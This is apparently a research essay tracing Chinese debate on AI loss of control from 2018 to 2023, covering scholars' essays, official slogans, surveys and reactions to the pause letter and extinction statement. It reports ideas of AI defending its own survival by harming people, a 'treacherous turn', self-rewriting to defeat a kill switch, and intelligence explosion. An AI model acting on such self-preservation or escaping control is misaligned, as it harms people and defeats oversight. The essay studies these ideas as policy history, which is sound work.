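In 2018, some months before the Politburo's session on AI, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang treated superintelligence as an existential risk in a long essay. Zhao was well known in China and worked at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution. Jeffrey Ding, who brought the essay to English readers in the newsletter *The Bostrom of China?*, lists Zhao's conditions for safety. Humans would need practically limitless energy, so that they did not have to compete with a superintelligence for resources. Engineers should build a kind of bomb into every AI, to destroy it if it tried to rewrite its own program. Zhao also wanted a new world political order based on the classical idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". However, a superintelligence able to rewrite itself might also find a way round the bomb.

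In 2020 Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall (China's system for blocking foreign websites), warned that AI systems might come to defend a "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). He expected this to end in disaster for humanity. His work on censorship put him in a good position to know whether the subject was politically dangerous at the time.

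In August 2020 the *Journal of Engineering Studies* published two articles by historians of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their institute's project on the social risks of technology funded both. Wang Yanyu (2020), in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk"), called for a new academic field to study AI risk, including the risks of strong AI. Wang Yanyu doubted that existing governance could contain future risks, because ethical rules were failing, companies regulated themselves poorly, and no area of innovation was off limits. Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major technological risks and the crisis of human safety"), found serious gaps in every line of defence against dangerous technology. Liu Yidong wanted countries to turn from reckless innovation and competition to sustainable innovation and cooperation. Chinese technology policy in 2020 hardly fit that description, so the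 article is better evidence of open debate than another forecast of robots ruling humans would be, though its readers were presumably specialists.

Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua University, also began to mention AI safety in public talks around 2020, according to Sheehan, who adds that the remarks became more frequent and urgent in 2023. Sheehan does not describe what Yao said, so the remarks may have concerned catastrophe or only the unreliability of existing systems.

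The fullest technical treatment was *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), by Liu Yuqing and six colleagues, including Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018. It appeared in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government. According to the journal's English page, the paper went online on 1 June, before the "Ethical Norms" of that September.

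The authors name three sources of risk:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** A doctor using a brain-like diagnostic machine could judge its reliability only statistically, without knowing which facts about the patient had led to the diagnosis. Nor could anyone be sure that interference had not diverted the system from its purpose.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket failed because a number was too large for its computer, and faulty assumptions in trading software contributed to a crash on Wall Street. Hackers could attack an AGI as they attack other software.
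- **Autonomous consciousness that people cannot control.** An AGI might design the rules of its own development, and each improvement would make the next one faster, until the system was beyond human understanding.

This third source leads to the argument about an "intelligence explosion". The authors borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape and computer abilities as a rising sea. The critical point comes when the water covers the ability to design AI, because computers then take over that work from people. A weak AI obeys because people can control it, but once it is stronger than they are, they can no longer assume that it will keep obeying. Bostrom calls this change the "treacherous turn". Early tests therefore do not show how the system will behave later. To avoid the catastrophe they otherwise expected, the authors wanted researchers to set the starting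 conditions so that any explosion would stay within limits people could accept.

They proposed countermeasures for two stages, research and use. During research, scientists should make models easier to interpret, set explicit rules for each basic action, monitor the system as it runs and interrupt it when it departs from approved values. They should also standardise model designs, training methods, datasets and safety checks. When AGI comes into use, developers should shape its motives as well as limit its abilities. The authors took four methods of shaping motives from Bostrom: stating rules or goals directly, training the system to have modest ambitions, starting from an agent that already has good motives, and having the system work out its own norms by a set procedure. They saw problems with several of these. For example, an AI told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial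 muscles instead of making them happy. They also recommended more international cooperation and more training of Chinese specialists.

Logogram finds the paper meandering and at times confused. The paper lists autonomous consciousness as a danger but also recommends research that would help AGI develop it. It calls evolutionary algorithms a possible way to give machines human values, then in the next paragraph describes reproducing the evolution of those values as extremely difficult. Despite these faults, the paper is relevant here because its references show how Bostrom's argument travelled from an Oxford book into work funded by a Chinese state academy.

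The funding came from an Academy consulting project on AI *anquan* and "independent control", whose number dates it to 2019, the year after Xi's call for "controllable" AI. Huang had been writing about machines that surpass people since 2015, so he did not get the idea from the official phrase. But the phrase may have helped him and his colleagues get funding and present, under a respectable heading, an argument that the leadership had not yet made.

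The paper's audience was small at first. The authors complained that Chinese academics and companies focused on developing AI and rarely paid attention to AGI safety. Sheehan judged that extreme risks stayed on the margins of technical and policy debate until ChatGPT. The Chinese version has had about 24,000 visits on the journal's website, but that count includes the years after 2022, when foreign and Chinese interest in the paper grew.

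### A survey and a speech

Many Chinese researchers and students accepted the danger in principle, though few worked on it. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) is based on an anonymous online survey that received 1,032 valid responses from May to July 2021. About 68% of respondents thought strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77% thought people should develop it anyway. Among 63 experts with honours from leading Chinese AI and computing organisations, the figures were 72% and 79%. When respondents described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned machines that nobody could control.

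The survey spread partly through the researchers' own WeChat contacts, and nearly 30% of respondents worked in AI, so it is weak evidence of what the Chinese public thought. Respondents could also answer "yes" whether they thought the danger was remote or likely. Many expected strong AI in 2050 or later, which may explain why so many believed in the danger and still favoured development. Still, four established organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Computer Federation, helped invite experts to answer a questionnaire on whether AI threatened human existence, and apparently saw nothing improper in the question. Zeng and Sun published the results only in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so the percentages did not influence the earlier debate.

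Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, discussed loss of control of AI at an official event in 2022, the annual internet conference in Wuzhen. Zhang said experts had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines' intelligence approached or surpassed that of humans, but "we have already lost control" while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. Logogram, who translated the speech, notes that Zhang was also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

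Zhang meant something milder than a machine that people cannot stop. Neural networks were hard to explain and easy to fool, and Zhang stressed biased algorithms and deepfake fraud as examples. Zhang wanted laws and public pressure to counter deliberate misuse, and testing and supervision at every stage of development to prevent accidents. A search for *shikong* would return both the speech and the 2021 paper, although they describe different dangers. The speech, in which Zhang said that control had already failed, probably had the most official setting of all the scientists' contributions before ChatGPT.

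### What may be missing

None of these texts has a record of deletion, but surviving texts are a biased sample. Journals and newspapers keep archives, while WeChat posts disappear when an author closes an account or a censor removes them. It can be hard to tell afterwards which happened. The popular debate was therefore almost certainly larger than what remains, and it may have been angrier. The choice of search terms adds another bias. Wasil and Durgin began with *tongyong rengong zhineng*, now the usual Chinese term for AGI, and looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks. This method favours believers over sceptics like William Wang, and can miss older articles about "strong AI". Wasil and Durgin said that their selection was not comprehensive.

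Later coverage gives some idea of what censors or cautious editors might have cut. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) found that Chinese outlets summarised foreign warnings about superintelligence faithfully but often softened or dropped passages that cast China or the Party as a threat. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* notes that an outsider can seldom tell whether the writer, the editor or the state removed a passage. Hawking's speech in Beijing contained no passages of this kind, so an editor in 2017 could print all of it, including the part about extinction, without having to decide whether to cut anything about the Party.

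## "Safe, reliable and controllable": official phrases on AI, 2018–2022

While Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun were arguing over whether to build strong AI, Chinese officials settled on a formula for handling the technology's dangers. AI should be *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控), meaning safe or secure, reliable, and controllable. *Kekong* is close to the opposite of *shikong*, loss of control, and both contain the character *kong* (控), "control". Writers could therefore present machines escaping human control as a subject the leadership had already raised, although it is less clear that the leadership had done so.

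### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" dates back to at least July 2017, fifteen months before the remarks by Xi in October 2018 that specialists tend to cite. That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published the *New Generation AI Development Plan*, which aimed to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. An early paragraph on the technology's uncertainty warns that AI might change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It therefore calls on officials to look ahead, reduce the risks as far as possible, and "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展).

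Nothing in that paragraph concerns machines that disobey. The plan's passage on supervision also deals with practical matters. Officials were to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and so keep AI "within a safe and controllable range". The closest the State Council came to discussing loss of control was a passing call for international research on "robot alienation" (*jiqiren yihua*). It didn't define the term, but in Marxist theory alienation is the process by which something people have made comes to dominate them, so the phrase could cover a robot takeover.

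Xi used the phrase on 31 October 2018, at the Politburo study session where Gao Wen lectured. The public account omits what Gao told the leaders. Most of Xinhua's report, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), is about growth and competition. Xi described AI as a "lead goose" that pulls other industries along, urged scientists into the "no man's land" of research, and wanted more AI in schools, hospitals and public security. Near the end, he called for better analysis and prevention of AI's "potential risks", for protecting the people's interests and national security, and for ensuring that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and ethical principles to keep AI's development "healthy".

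Whoever drafted these remarks seems to have worked from the State Council's 2017 plan. Xi's list of AI's new characteristics, from deep learning to "autonomous operation", matches the plan's item by item. Both lists treat autonomy simply as a feature of the technology, with no suggestion that it might cause trouble. Xi's later use of the phrase gave it far more authority.

### Controllable by whom?

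Sheehan thinks Party leaders used this phrase in contexts that pointed more to national security and sovereign control over AI than to the technical safety of the systems. The history of the word "controllable" gives this reading some support. In April 2016 Xi told a meeting on internet policy that dependence on other countries' core technology was China's greatest hidden danger. He compared an internet company that relied on foreign components to a house built on someone else's foundations. That October he called for faster replacement of foreign technology with "independent and controllable" Chinese products, and for a "secure and controllable" information technology system. Both speeches are in a collection that Sichuan University compiled in 2019.

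The same concern was prominent in the weeks before the AI session. In September 2018 the government issued a national standard, GB/T 36630, for rating how "secure and controllable" computers and office software were. On 26 October Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured senior members of the national legislature on AI. He told them that China should have its own core AI technologies and devices, according to *CHINA-INTERNAL*, a summary by the Indian research group CCAS. Officials could easily have associated the word "controllable" with chips that autumn.

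Three similar phrases were in use, and they are easy to confuse:

| Chinese | English | Typical subject |
|---|---|---|
| 自主可控 (*zizhu kekong*) | Independent and controllable | Hardware, software and supply chains that do not depend on foreigners |
| 安全可控 (*anquan kekong*) | Secure (or safe) and controllable | Computers and imported technology, later also AI systems |
| 安全、可靠、可控 (*anquan, kekao, kekong*) | Safe (or secure), reliable and controllable | AI's risks to society and to national security |

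The text of the 2018 report does not fit well with reading "controllable" as sovereign control. Xi asked for sovereign control two paragraphs earlier and in different words, saying that China had to keep core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". "Controllable" comes later, between potential risks and ethics, which would be an odd place to call for independence from American suppliers. Xinhua's report of the 2025 study session also separates the two ideas, using "independent and controllable" for hardware and software and the three-part phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" for risk. DigiChina's editors take *zizhu* ("independent") to mean freedom from troublesome foreign dependencies, and the three-part phrase does not contain that word.

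Xi applied even "secure and controllable" to foreign technology, so the phrase did not simply mean "made in China". In the April 2016 speech, he distinguished technologies that China could import, as long as they were secure and controllable, from those it had to invent for itself.

Sheehan's point about national security is better supported, since Xi named national security in the same sentence as the phrase. But that doesn't show that Xi was warning about rogue AI. The most natural reading is that the state should be able to keep AI's effects in general within limits it chooses. An AI system that nobody could stop would exceed those limits, but so might a wave of layoffs or a leak of personal data.

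### From "controllable" to "under human control"

The phrase acquired a more technical meaning through the science ministry. The office carrying out the 2017 plan, based in the ministry, set up an expert committee on AI governance. On 17 June 2019, after collecting suggestions online, the committee published eight principles for "responsible AI" (*Governance Principles for New Generation AI*). The introduction repeats the three-part phrase. Under the heading "secure and controllable", the committee asked developers to make AI systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and resistant to interference. It also said that people should gradually become able to audit the systems, supervise them and trace what they had done. Less than eight months after Xi's speech, a state committee was therefore using "controllable" to describe how a system works, whether it was made in China or America.

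The committee, chaired by Xue Lan, went further in September 2021 with its "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". One of the six norms was to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan regards this as the first hint that concerns specific to advanced AI were entering Chinese policy.

The norms only advised companies to keep AI under human control, and the binding rules that followed in 2022 did not make this a requirement. Those rules, which the CAC issued on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required companies to complete "safety/security evaluations". According to Sheehan, the purpose was to stop the spread of politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' rights.

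The old wording, "controllable", doesn't specify who has control, which could be the Chinese state, a company or an engineer. The new wording, "under human control", specifies that people do, so the contrast is now between people and machines instead of between China and its suppliers. A Chinese model running on Chinese chips would still count as home-grown technology if its operators lost control of it, but it would break the 2021 norm. An American model that stayed under its operators' control would comply. The word "always" also matters, because people may be unable to control a system after it improves, even if they can control it today. Gao, Huang and their colleagues had made that argument in their paper three months earlier, though the dates alone don't show that the paper influenced the committee.

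Still, the norm can be read as covering less serious failures. A hospital that could not overrule its diagnostic software would fail to keep AI under human control, but this would not endanger humanity. Xi adopted the wording in 2023, which gave it much more weight but did not make clear which kind of failure he had in mind.

### Quoting the phrase as a licence

An official phrase this vague can be useful to writers. They can quote the leadership's call for controllable AI and present an article on runaway machines as a contribution to that goal. The quotation gives a nervous editor some protection. A censor would find it awkward to object that the leaders meant something else, since they never explained what they meant.

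The clearest example from these years is the committee's own 2019 text. The committee opened with the official phrase and ended by calling for continued research on the potential risks of "more advanced" AI in the future, so that AI would always develop in a direction that benefits humanity. Xi had spoken of "potential risks" without mentioning any particular kind of AI. The committee applied the same words to systems that did not yet exist, and opening with the official phrase made this look like implementation of existing policy. But the state had created the committee to write about AI governance, so its members hardly needed the phrase for protection, and for them it was more of a mandate. They also did not go as far as using the word *shikong* ("loss of control").

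A project with "independent control" in its title funded Gao and Huang's paper. The phrase is a supply-chain term, but Gao and Huang wrote about machines that might be beyond any country's control.

Later authors used official quotations in a similar way. In a 2025 opinion piece for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language sister of the *Global Times*, Zhang Xin quoted a newer statement by Xi that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. Zhang called it a fundamental guide, then listed algorithmic bias, misuse of data, privacy leaks, deepfakes, lost jobs, ethical failures and "even loss of control of the technology" (*jishu shikong*). Because Xi's statement covered all these risks, Zhang did not have to argue for any of them. Readers could gather that loss of control was a respectable concern, but Zhang went straight on to criticise Western countries for their technology blockades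 without explaining how it might happen.

In April 2025 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the older phrase in an essay for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Chen wanted better risk assessment and prevention so that new technologies would be "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2025) took the repetition of this slogan as a sign of concern about loss of control. The slogan is weak evidence of that, because in the same paragraph Chen also accused advanced countries of maliciously blocking others from catching up, and said that AI could reshape global power structures. He may have been thinking of loss of control, foreign pressure or both. The ambiguity also leaves room for readers to interpret the phrase differently, since Sheehan had connected the same words with sovereignty.

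### Or just a habit

Another explanation is that Chinese authors quote their leaders out of custom and would have published the same arguments without the quotations, as some of them did. Jiang Xiaoyuan was using *shikong* two years before the State Council's plan, and Zhao Tingyang's essay came out before Xi's speech. In February 2025, eleven weeks before the Politburo returned to AI, the international relations scholar Lu Chuanying argued in a journal run by *People's Daily* that existential risks from AI belonged on the national security agenda. Lu could have drawn on the 2018 phrase, but Xi had not yet given his stronger warning.

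Quoting Xi is also so common that it reveals little about an author's motives. Some academic articles consist of commentary on his remarks about AI. Yang Xiujun (2024), a professor at Shanghai University's School of Marxism, grouped them under the themes of strategic opportunity, the benefits of technology, ethics and people's livelihoods. Beijing Institute of Technology's political study guide for May 2025 listed Xi's latest speeches as required reading for staff and students. Its optional readings included an article by Gao Wen about seizing AI's "historic opportunity", with a subtitle about deeply understanding Xi's statements on the subject. Gao had co-written a warning of catastrophe four years earlier.

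The official quotations in these texts probably reflect habit more than a need for permission to publish. None of those who used them was in an obviously weak position. They include a government committee, a minister and a commentator for a state newspaper. Stronger evidence that a quotation helped a text get published would be a case where an editor accepted a junior researcher's unwelcome argument only after a quotation from Xi was added at the top, but such bargaining seldom becomes public.

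The phrase may have had more influence on which arguments seemed natural. In a short passage of the 2017 plan on "guiding public opinion", the State Council told officials to use old and new media to publicise AI's achievements, so that the whole of society would agree on its healthy development, and to guide opinion on the social, ethical and legal problems that AI might bring. "Safe, reliable and controllable" suits that programme well, because it presupposes that China will build AI and describes only what the technology should be like. Research on explaining, testing or interrupting AI systems fits easily under this heading. Zhou Zhihua's advice in 2018 not to work on strong AI at all would have been much harder to present as a way of making AI controllable.

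## The pause letter and the extinction statement in China, 2023

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In May, another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. Both texts were much blunter than the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", and both were signed by Chinese scientists and reported by Chinese outlets. China's leaders also mentioned AI's risks twice in those months. The public debate and the official statements were only days or weeks apart, and their order is fairly easy to establish.

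### The two texts

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. It sought to pause the race towards larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general. It asked whether people should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization".

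The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as it is for pandemics and nuclear war. It does not propose a pause or any other policy. The Center explained that even experts could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to "open up discussion". Reluctance to talk about extinction was evidently not limited to China. If some Chinese scientists kept quiet before 2023, they may have feared ridicule from colleagues as much as censorship.

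### The Chinese signatories

Anyone could add a name to the pause letter through an online form, and the Institute's page gives a contact address for people whose names were added by mistake, so the best evidence that someone signed is their own statement. Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, confirmed his signature in an interview that *Wen Hui Bao* printed on 12 May under a headline about why he had signed. His name is also on the Center's list of signatories to the extinction statement.

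The evidence that Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter is second-hand. Logogram names him as a signatory, which would fit his earlier warnings, and describes a mid-2025 interview in which he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5. Logogram finds that implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. In the same interview, Huang said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it was too sharp, which is hard to reconcile with supporting a pause. Huang is not among the signatories the Center displays for the extinction statement.

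Several less famous signatories explained why they signed to the *South China Morning Post*, in a report that Communications Today reprinted as *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*. The most extreme worry came from Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University, who thought that people had only a couple of years before AI outgrew them and could not simply pray that a smarter AI would have compassion for humans. Zhang Yizhe of Nanjing University of Science and Technology disagreed with parts of the letter but was concerned about security and lost jobs. Alfonso Ngan of the University of Hong Kong wanted time for universities to decide what to do about ChatGPT and homework.

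| Signatory | Position | Text signed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Both | His interview in *Wen Hui Bao*, and the Center for AI Safety's list |
| Huang Tiejun | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Pause letter | Logogram |
| Cai Hengjin | Wuhan University | Pause letter | Interview reprinted by Communications Today |
| Zhang Yizhe | Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Pause letter | Interview reprinted by Communications Today |
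| Zhang Yaqin | Tsinghua University, formerly president of Baidu | Extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety's list |
| Zhan Xianyuan | Tsinghua University | Extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety's list |
| Zhang Jianyi | Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute | Extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety's list |

Of these people, Zeng probably had the closest connection to AI policy, as a member of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Signing did him no visible harm. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he later joined the leadership of China's AI safety institute. MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, was collecting encouraging examples. Less established signatories may have fared differently.

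### How Chinese outlets reported the pause letter

The state newspaper *China Daily* gave the letter one of its clearest endorsements in a 3 April opinion piece, *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023). The newspaper said it was time to press a "suspension button" for giant AI systems, and that this was the only way to stop high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable. According to the photo caption, leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause or even a slowdown. Ten days later, in the *Science and Technology Daily* article *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, Gong (2023) wrote that the letter was imperfect but that "the spirit in which it is written is correct". Gong wanted laws on AI "before it's too late".

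Both articles were in English, so they are weaker evidence of what editors would print for a domestic audience. Neither discussed what a pause would mean for Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies were then still trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and a ban on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have mainly restricted their American competitors, so a Chinese newspaper could support it without asking any company at home to give up much.

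State media also carried criticism of the letter. On 2 April CGTN (2023), the international arm of the state broadcaster, published a story based on a Reuters report. In it, the researcher Dori-Hacohen, who had co-written one of the papers the letter cites, called it "pretty rich" for Elon Musk to have signed, given the reported rise in misinformation on Twitter after he bought it. The suspicion of Musk's motives in CGTN's story therefore came from someone who studied AI's dangers, by way of a foreign news agency.

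The cybersecurity site 安全内参 (*Anquan Neican*) described the letter's argument and printed its full text in Chinese. The site was inclined to agree that AI research had entered an "out-of-control" (*shikong*) race, if even the makers of AI systems could not fully understand or control them. It applied *shikong* to the competition between companies, as the letter had applied "out-of-control", and not to an AI system that had escaped its operators.

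The letter also suited WeChat's more excitable style. The headline of Redian News' *别让GPT-4再进化!马斯克带头签署千人联名信,紧急呼吁AI实验室立即暂停研究*, reposted from WeChat, begins "Don't let GPT-4 evolve any further!" and puts Musk at the head of a thousand signatories. CISS, a think tank at Tsinghua University, was calmer. Its column on English words in the news, *【中国论坛热词解码】(第87期)专家呼吁暂停人工智能开发* (2023) ("Experts call for a pause in AI development"), said that it would be very hard to get the wider technology community to agree to a pause, and that governments were unlikely to act quickly.

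The longest treatment was a full page in *Wen Hui Bao* on 12 May, prompted by Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. *Wen Hui Bao* said his resignation had deepened people's worry that AI was already out of control, and asked whether humans would turn out to be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence.

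The experts quoted on the page were less alarmed. Liang Zheng, of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, described the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators cannot predict a technology's effects before it exists, and once it exists, acting is often too late or too expensive. But Liang pointed out that people had escaped the dilemma before, as when they fitted cars with brakes and, a century later, airbags. Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, the security company that Zhang Bo advised, said that chatbots make things up because of technical defects, not self-awareness. The reporter concluded that the signatories were not really afraid of AI surpassing humans, but of it making human life meaningless. This is a strange reading of the letter, because the reporter had just listed its questions, including whether to develop nonhuman minds that might surpass and replace people.

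Zeng, interviewed on the same page, better explained why someone would sign the pause letter. He said that companies were all building large models while few discussed how to prevent the risks, and that a six-month pause was worth trying but too short. He also regarded ChatGPT as information processing that only looked intelligent, so his support for a pause did not depend on believing that superintelligence was close.

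None of these articles shows a view count. A quick search found no coverage of the letter by The Paper or Guancha, two popular Chinese news sites, but they may still have covered it. Xinhua's own coverage and the threads on Zhihu and Weibo still need a proper search. Mockery of the letter would most likely be on Zhihu and Weibo, so the response was probably more hostile than the articles suggest.

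### A poll in the letter's first week

The research centre that Zeng directs ran an anonymous online questionnaire about the letter and had 566 responses by 4 April, six days after the news broke. In the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), Zeng and three colleagues reported a nearly even split:

| Response to the proposed pause | Share |
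|---|---|
| Pause systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.4% |
| Pause research on all large models | 5.7% |
| Do not pause | 30.6% |
| A pause would not work | 29.5% |

About 46% of the people who worked on large models opposed a pause. But 81% of that group, and 91% of all respondents, wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public services. Most respondents (86%) also expected large models to be good for society.

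The poll is not a good guide to Chinese public opinion, because about 92% of respondents already knew what giant AI models were and the lead author had signed the letter that respondents were judging. Their written comments are more useful. Some supporters of a pause feared that AI would become uncontrollable, enslave humanity or even destroy the world, while one opponent called the proposal "just a show". Chinese respondents were therefore writing about human extinction, at least anonymously, before either of that spring's leadership meetings, and the centre published its summary of their comments on its website.

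### The April and May leadership meetings

On 28 April the Politburo held its regular meeting on the economy. For the first time, the official report mentioned "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能), a term that can also mean AGI. In Heide's translation, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the leaders said that China should attach importance to developing it and construct an "innovation ecosystem", and that "importance should be attached to risk prevention". They did not name any risk. The *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, later described general AI as universal, autonomous, creative and able to learn.

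The sentence was promising for anyone who wanted to write about the dangers of AGI, because it mentioned both AGI and risk and carried the Politburo's authority. Officials seem to have understood it mainly as an instruction to develop the technology. Within weeks, Beijing's city government published two plans that promised developers of large models more computing power, data and research on algorithms, and it called the need for computing power "urgent". The plans also covered safety. City officials wanted independent organisations to test models, and regulators to assess those that could influence public opinion on a large scale. They also supported work on "intent alignment" (getting AI to do what people mean it to do), a research topic at the leading Western laboratories.

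Experts at the time mostly linked official concern to what chatbots might say. You Chuanman, a regulation specialist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, said "in essence, it's about the content", according to the *South China Morning Post*'s *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. The CAC's draft rules, published earlier in April, support that view because they were meant to keep generative AI from producing politically forbidden material.

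The second meeting was on 30 May, when Xi chaired the National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), the commission called for efforts to safeguard "political security" and to "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Heide translates the phrase about AI as "AI safety governance". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", but "security" is the more natural translation alongside political security and internet data.

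The commission also said that China had to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios". In Xinhua's Chinese report, this language concerns national security as a whole and comes well before the clause on AI. The commission gave AI only part of a sentence, but the Associated Press story carried as The Independent's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023) put it in the headline, so a hurried reader could take the worst-case language as a comment on AI.

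### Could either meeting have been a cue?

The first wave of discussion was a reaction to a letter from abroad. Neither meeting can have prompted it, because *China Daily*'s editorial, Gong's article and the poll were all finished before 28 April. The CAC's draft is a slightly more plausible cause, because Gong called for laws on AI two days after it appeared, but *China Daily* had endorsed the pause eight days before the draft.

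The extinction statement came out on the same day as the security commission's meeting. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported it the next day and named Zhang Yaqin, Zhan Xianyuan and Zeng as signatories. They very likely signed before Xinhua reported on the meeting. On 26 May, four days before the commission met, Robin Li had also warned at the Zhongguancun Forum of losing control of advanced AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* recorded. Li heads Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies. His speech was mostly about AI's benefits, but he gave the warning at an event that had opened with a congratulatory letter from Xi.

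The April Politburo meeting could have encouraged later discussion, such as the *Wen Hui Bao* page two weeks afterwards, though that page does not mention the Politburo. Hinton's resignation prompted the page, and the official document it refers to is the CAC's draft, which Liang praised for putting a "halter" on generative AI.

Zeng's next article is a better test, because it appeared in the state-run *Global Times* on 4 June, five days after the security meeting. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance also published it as *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks* defends both foreign statements and describes two ways that AI could threaten human survival. In the long term, a superintelligence might regard humans the way humans regard ants, and compete with them for resources. Zeng thought it more urgent to address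 a nearer danger, that an AI without real understanding would not know what life and death are. It could therefore make a fatal error without recognising it, and people might not notice in time. It could also inflame hostility between people or control lethal weapons. Zeng proposed a global AI safety committee in which every country would take part.

Zeng quoted neither the Politburo nor the commission, but he wrote repeatedly of AI's "steady and healthy development", much as Xi had asked in 2018 for its development to be "healthy". He also insisted that neither statement aimed to impede AI. That was true of the extinction statement but less accurate for the pause letter, which would have stopped some research for six months. The official preference for development seems to have affected how Zeng presented the argument, but it did not keep the *Global Times* from publishing discussion of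 extinction.

### From the June forum to the first international dialogue

Later that June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Huang's institution, held its safety forum. Western researchers and prominent Chinese computer scientists took part. Inviting them must have taken some time, so the security commission's meeting is unlikely to have prompted the forum. The April Politburo meeting might have made the organisers more comfortable holding it. The Academy has nonetheless not been a major producer of work on AI safety, according to logogram.

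On 18 July Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, used language much closer to the scientists' when he told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". According to MIRI, he also said that humanity needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng, who had signed both statements, also briefed the Council that month and said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. It is not known whether Zeng influenced Zhang's wording, and Zhang's speech was not addressed to Chinese editors.

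In October Andrew Yao and Xue Lan co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with Hinton and the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked AI could lead to "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, as Sheehan reports. This was a greater demand on companies than the extinction statement had made, and it would apply to Chinese companies too. Sheehan thinks Yao's name carried particular weight. Yao had returned to China in 2004 after thirty years at American universities, and alumni of the selective class he founded at Tsinghua now run leading AI start-ups.

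From 18 to 20 October, more than twenty scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Yao and Zhang Yaqin convened it with Bengio and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had signed the pause letter. Their joint statement, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, called global coordination critical to stop "uncontrolled frontier AI development from posing unacceptable risks to humanity". Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang Yaqin heads, published an account of the meeting and the statement on its Chinese website, so the text was also for Chinese readers. The account lists Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, an adviser to the Beijing Academy, among the signatories. Huang did not sign until the second dialogue,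 in Beijing, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

China announced Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for human control of AI, in the same week as the Ditchley meeting. The scientists had planned their dialogue before the initiative was public, and its drafters must have written it before the scientists released their statement. But the scientists had some connection to official policymaking, since Zeng belonged to the committee that produced the similar 2021 norm.

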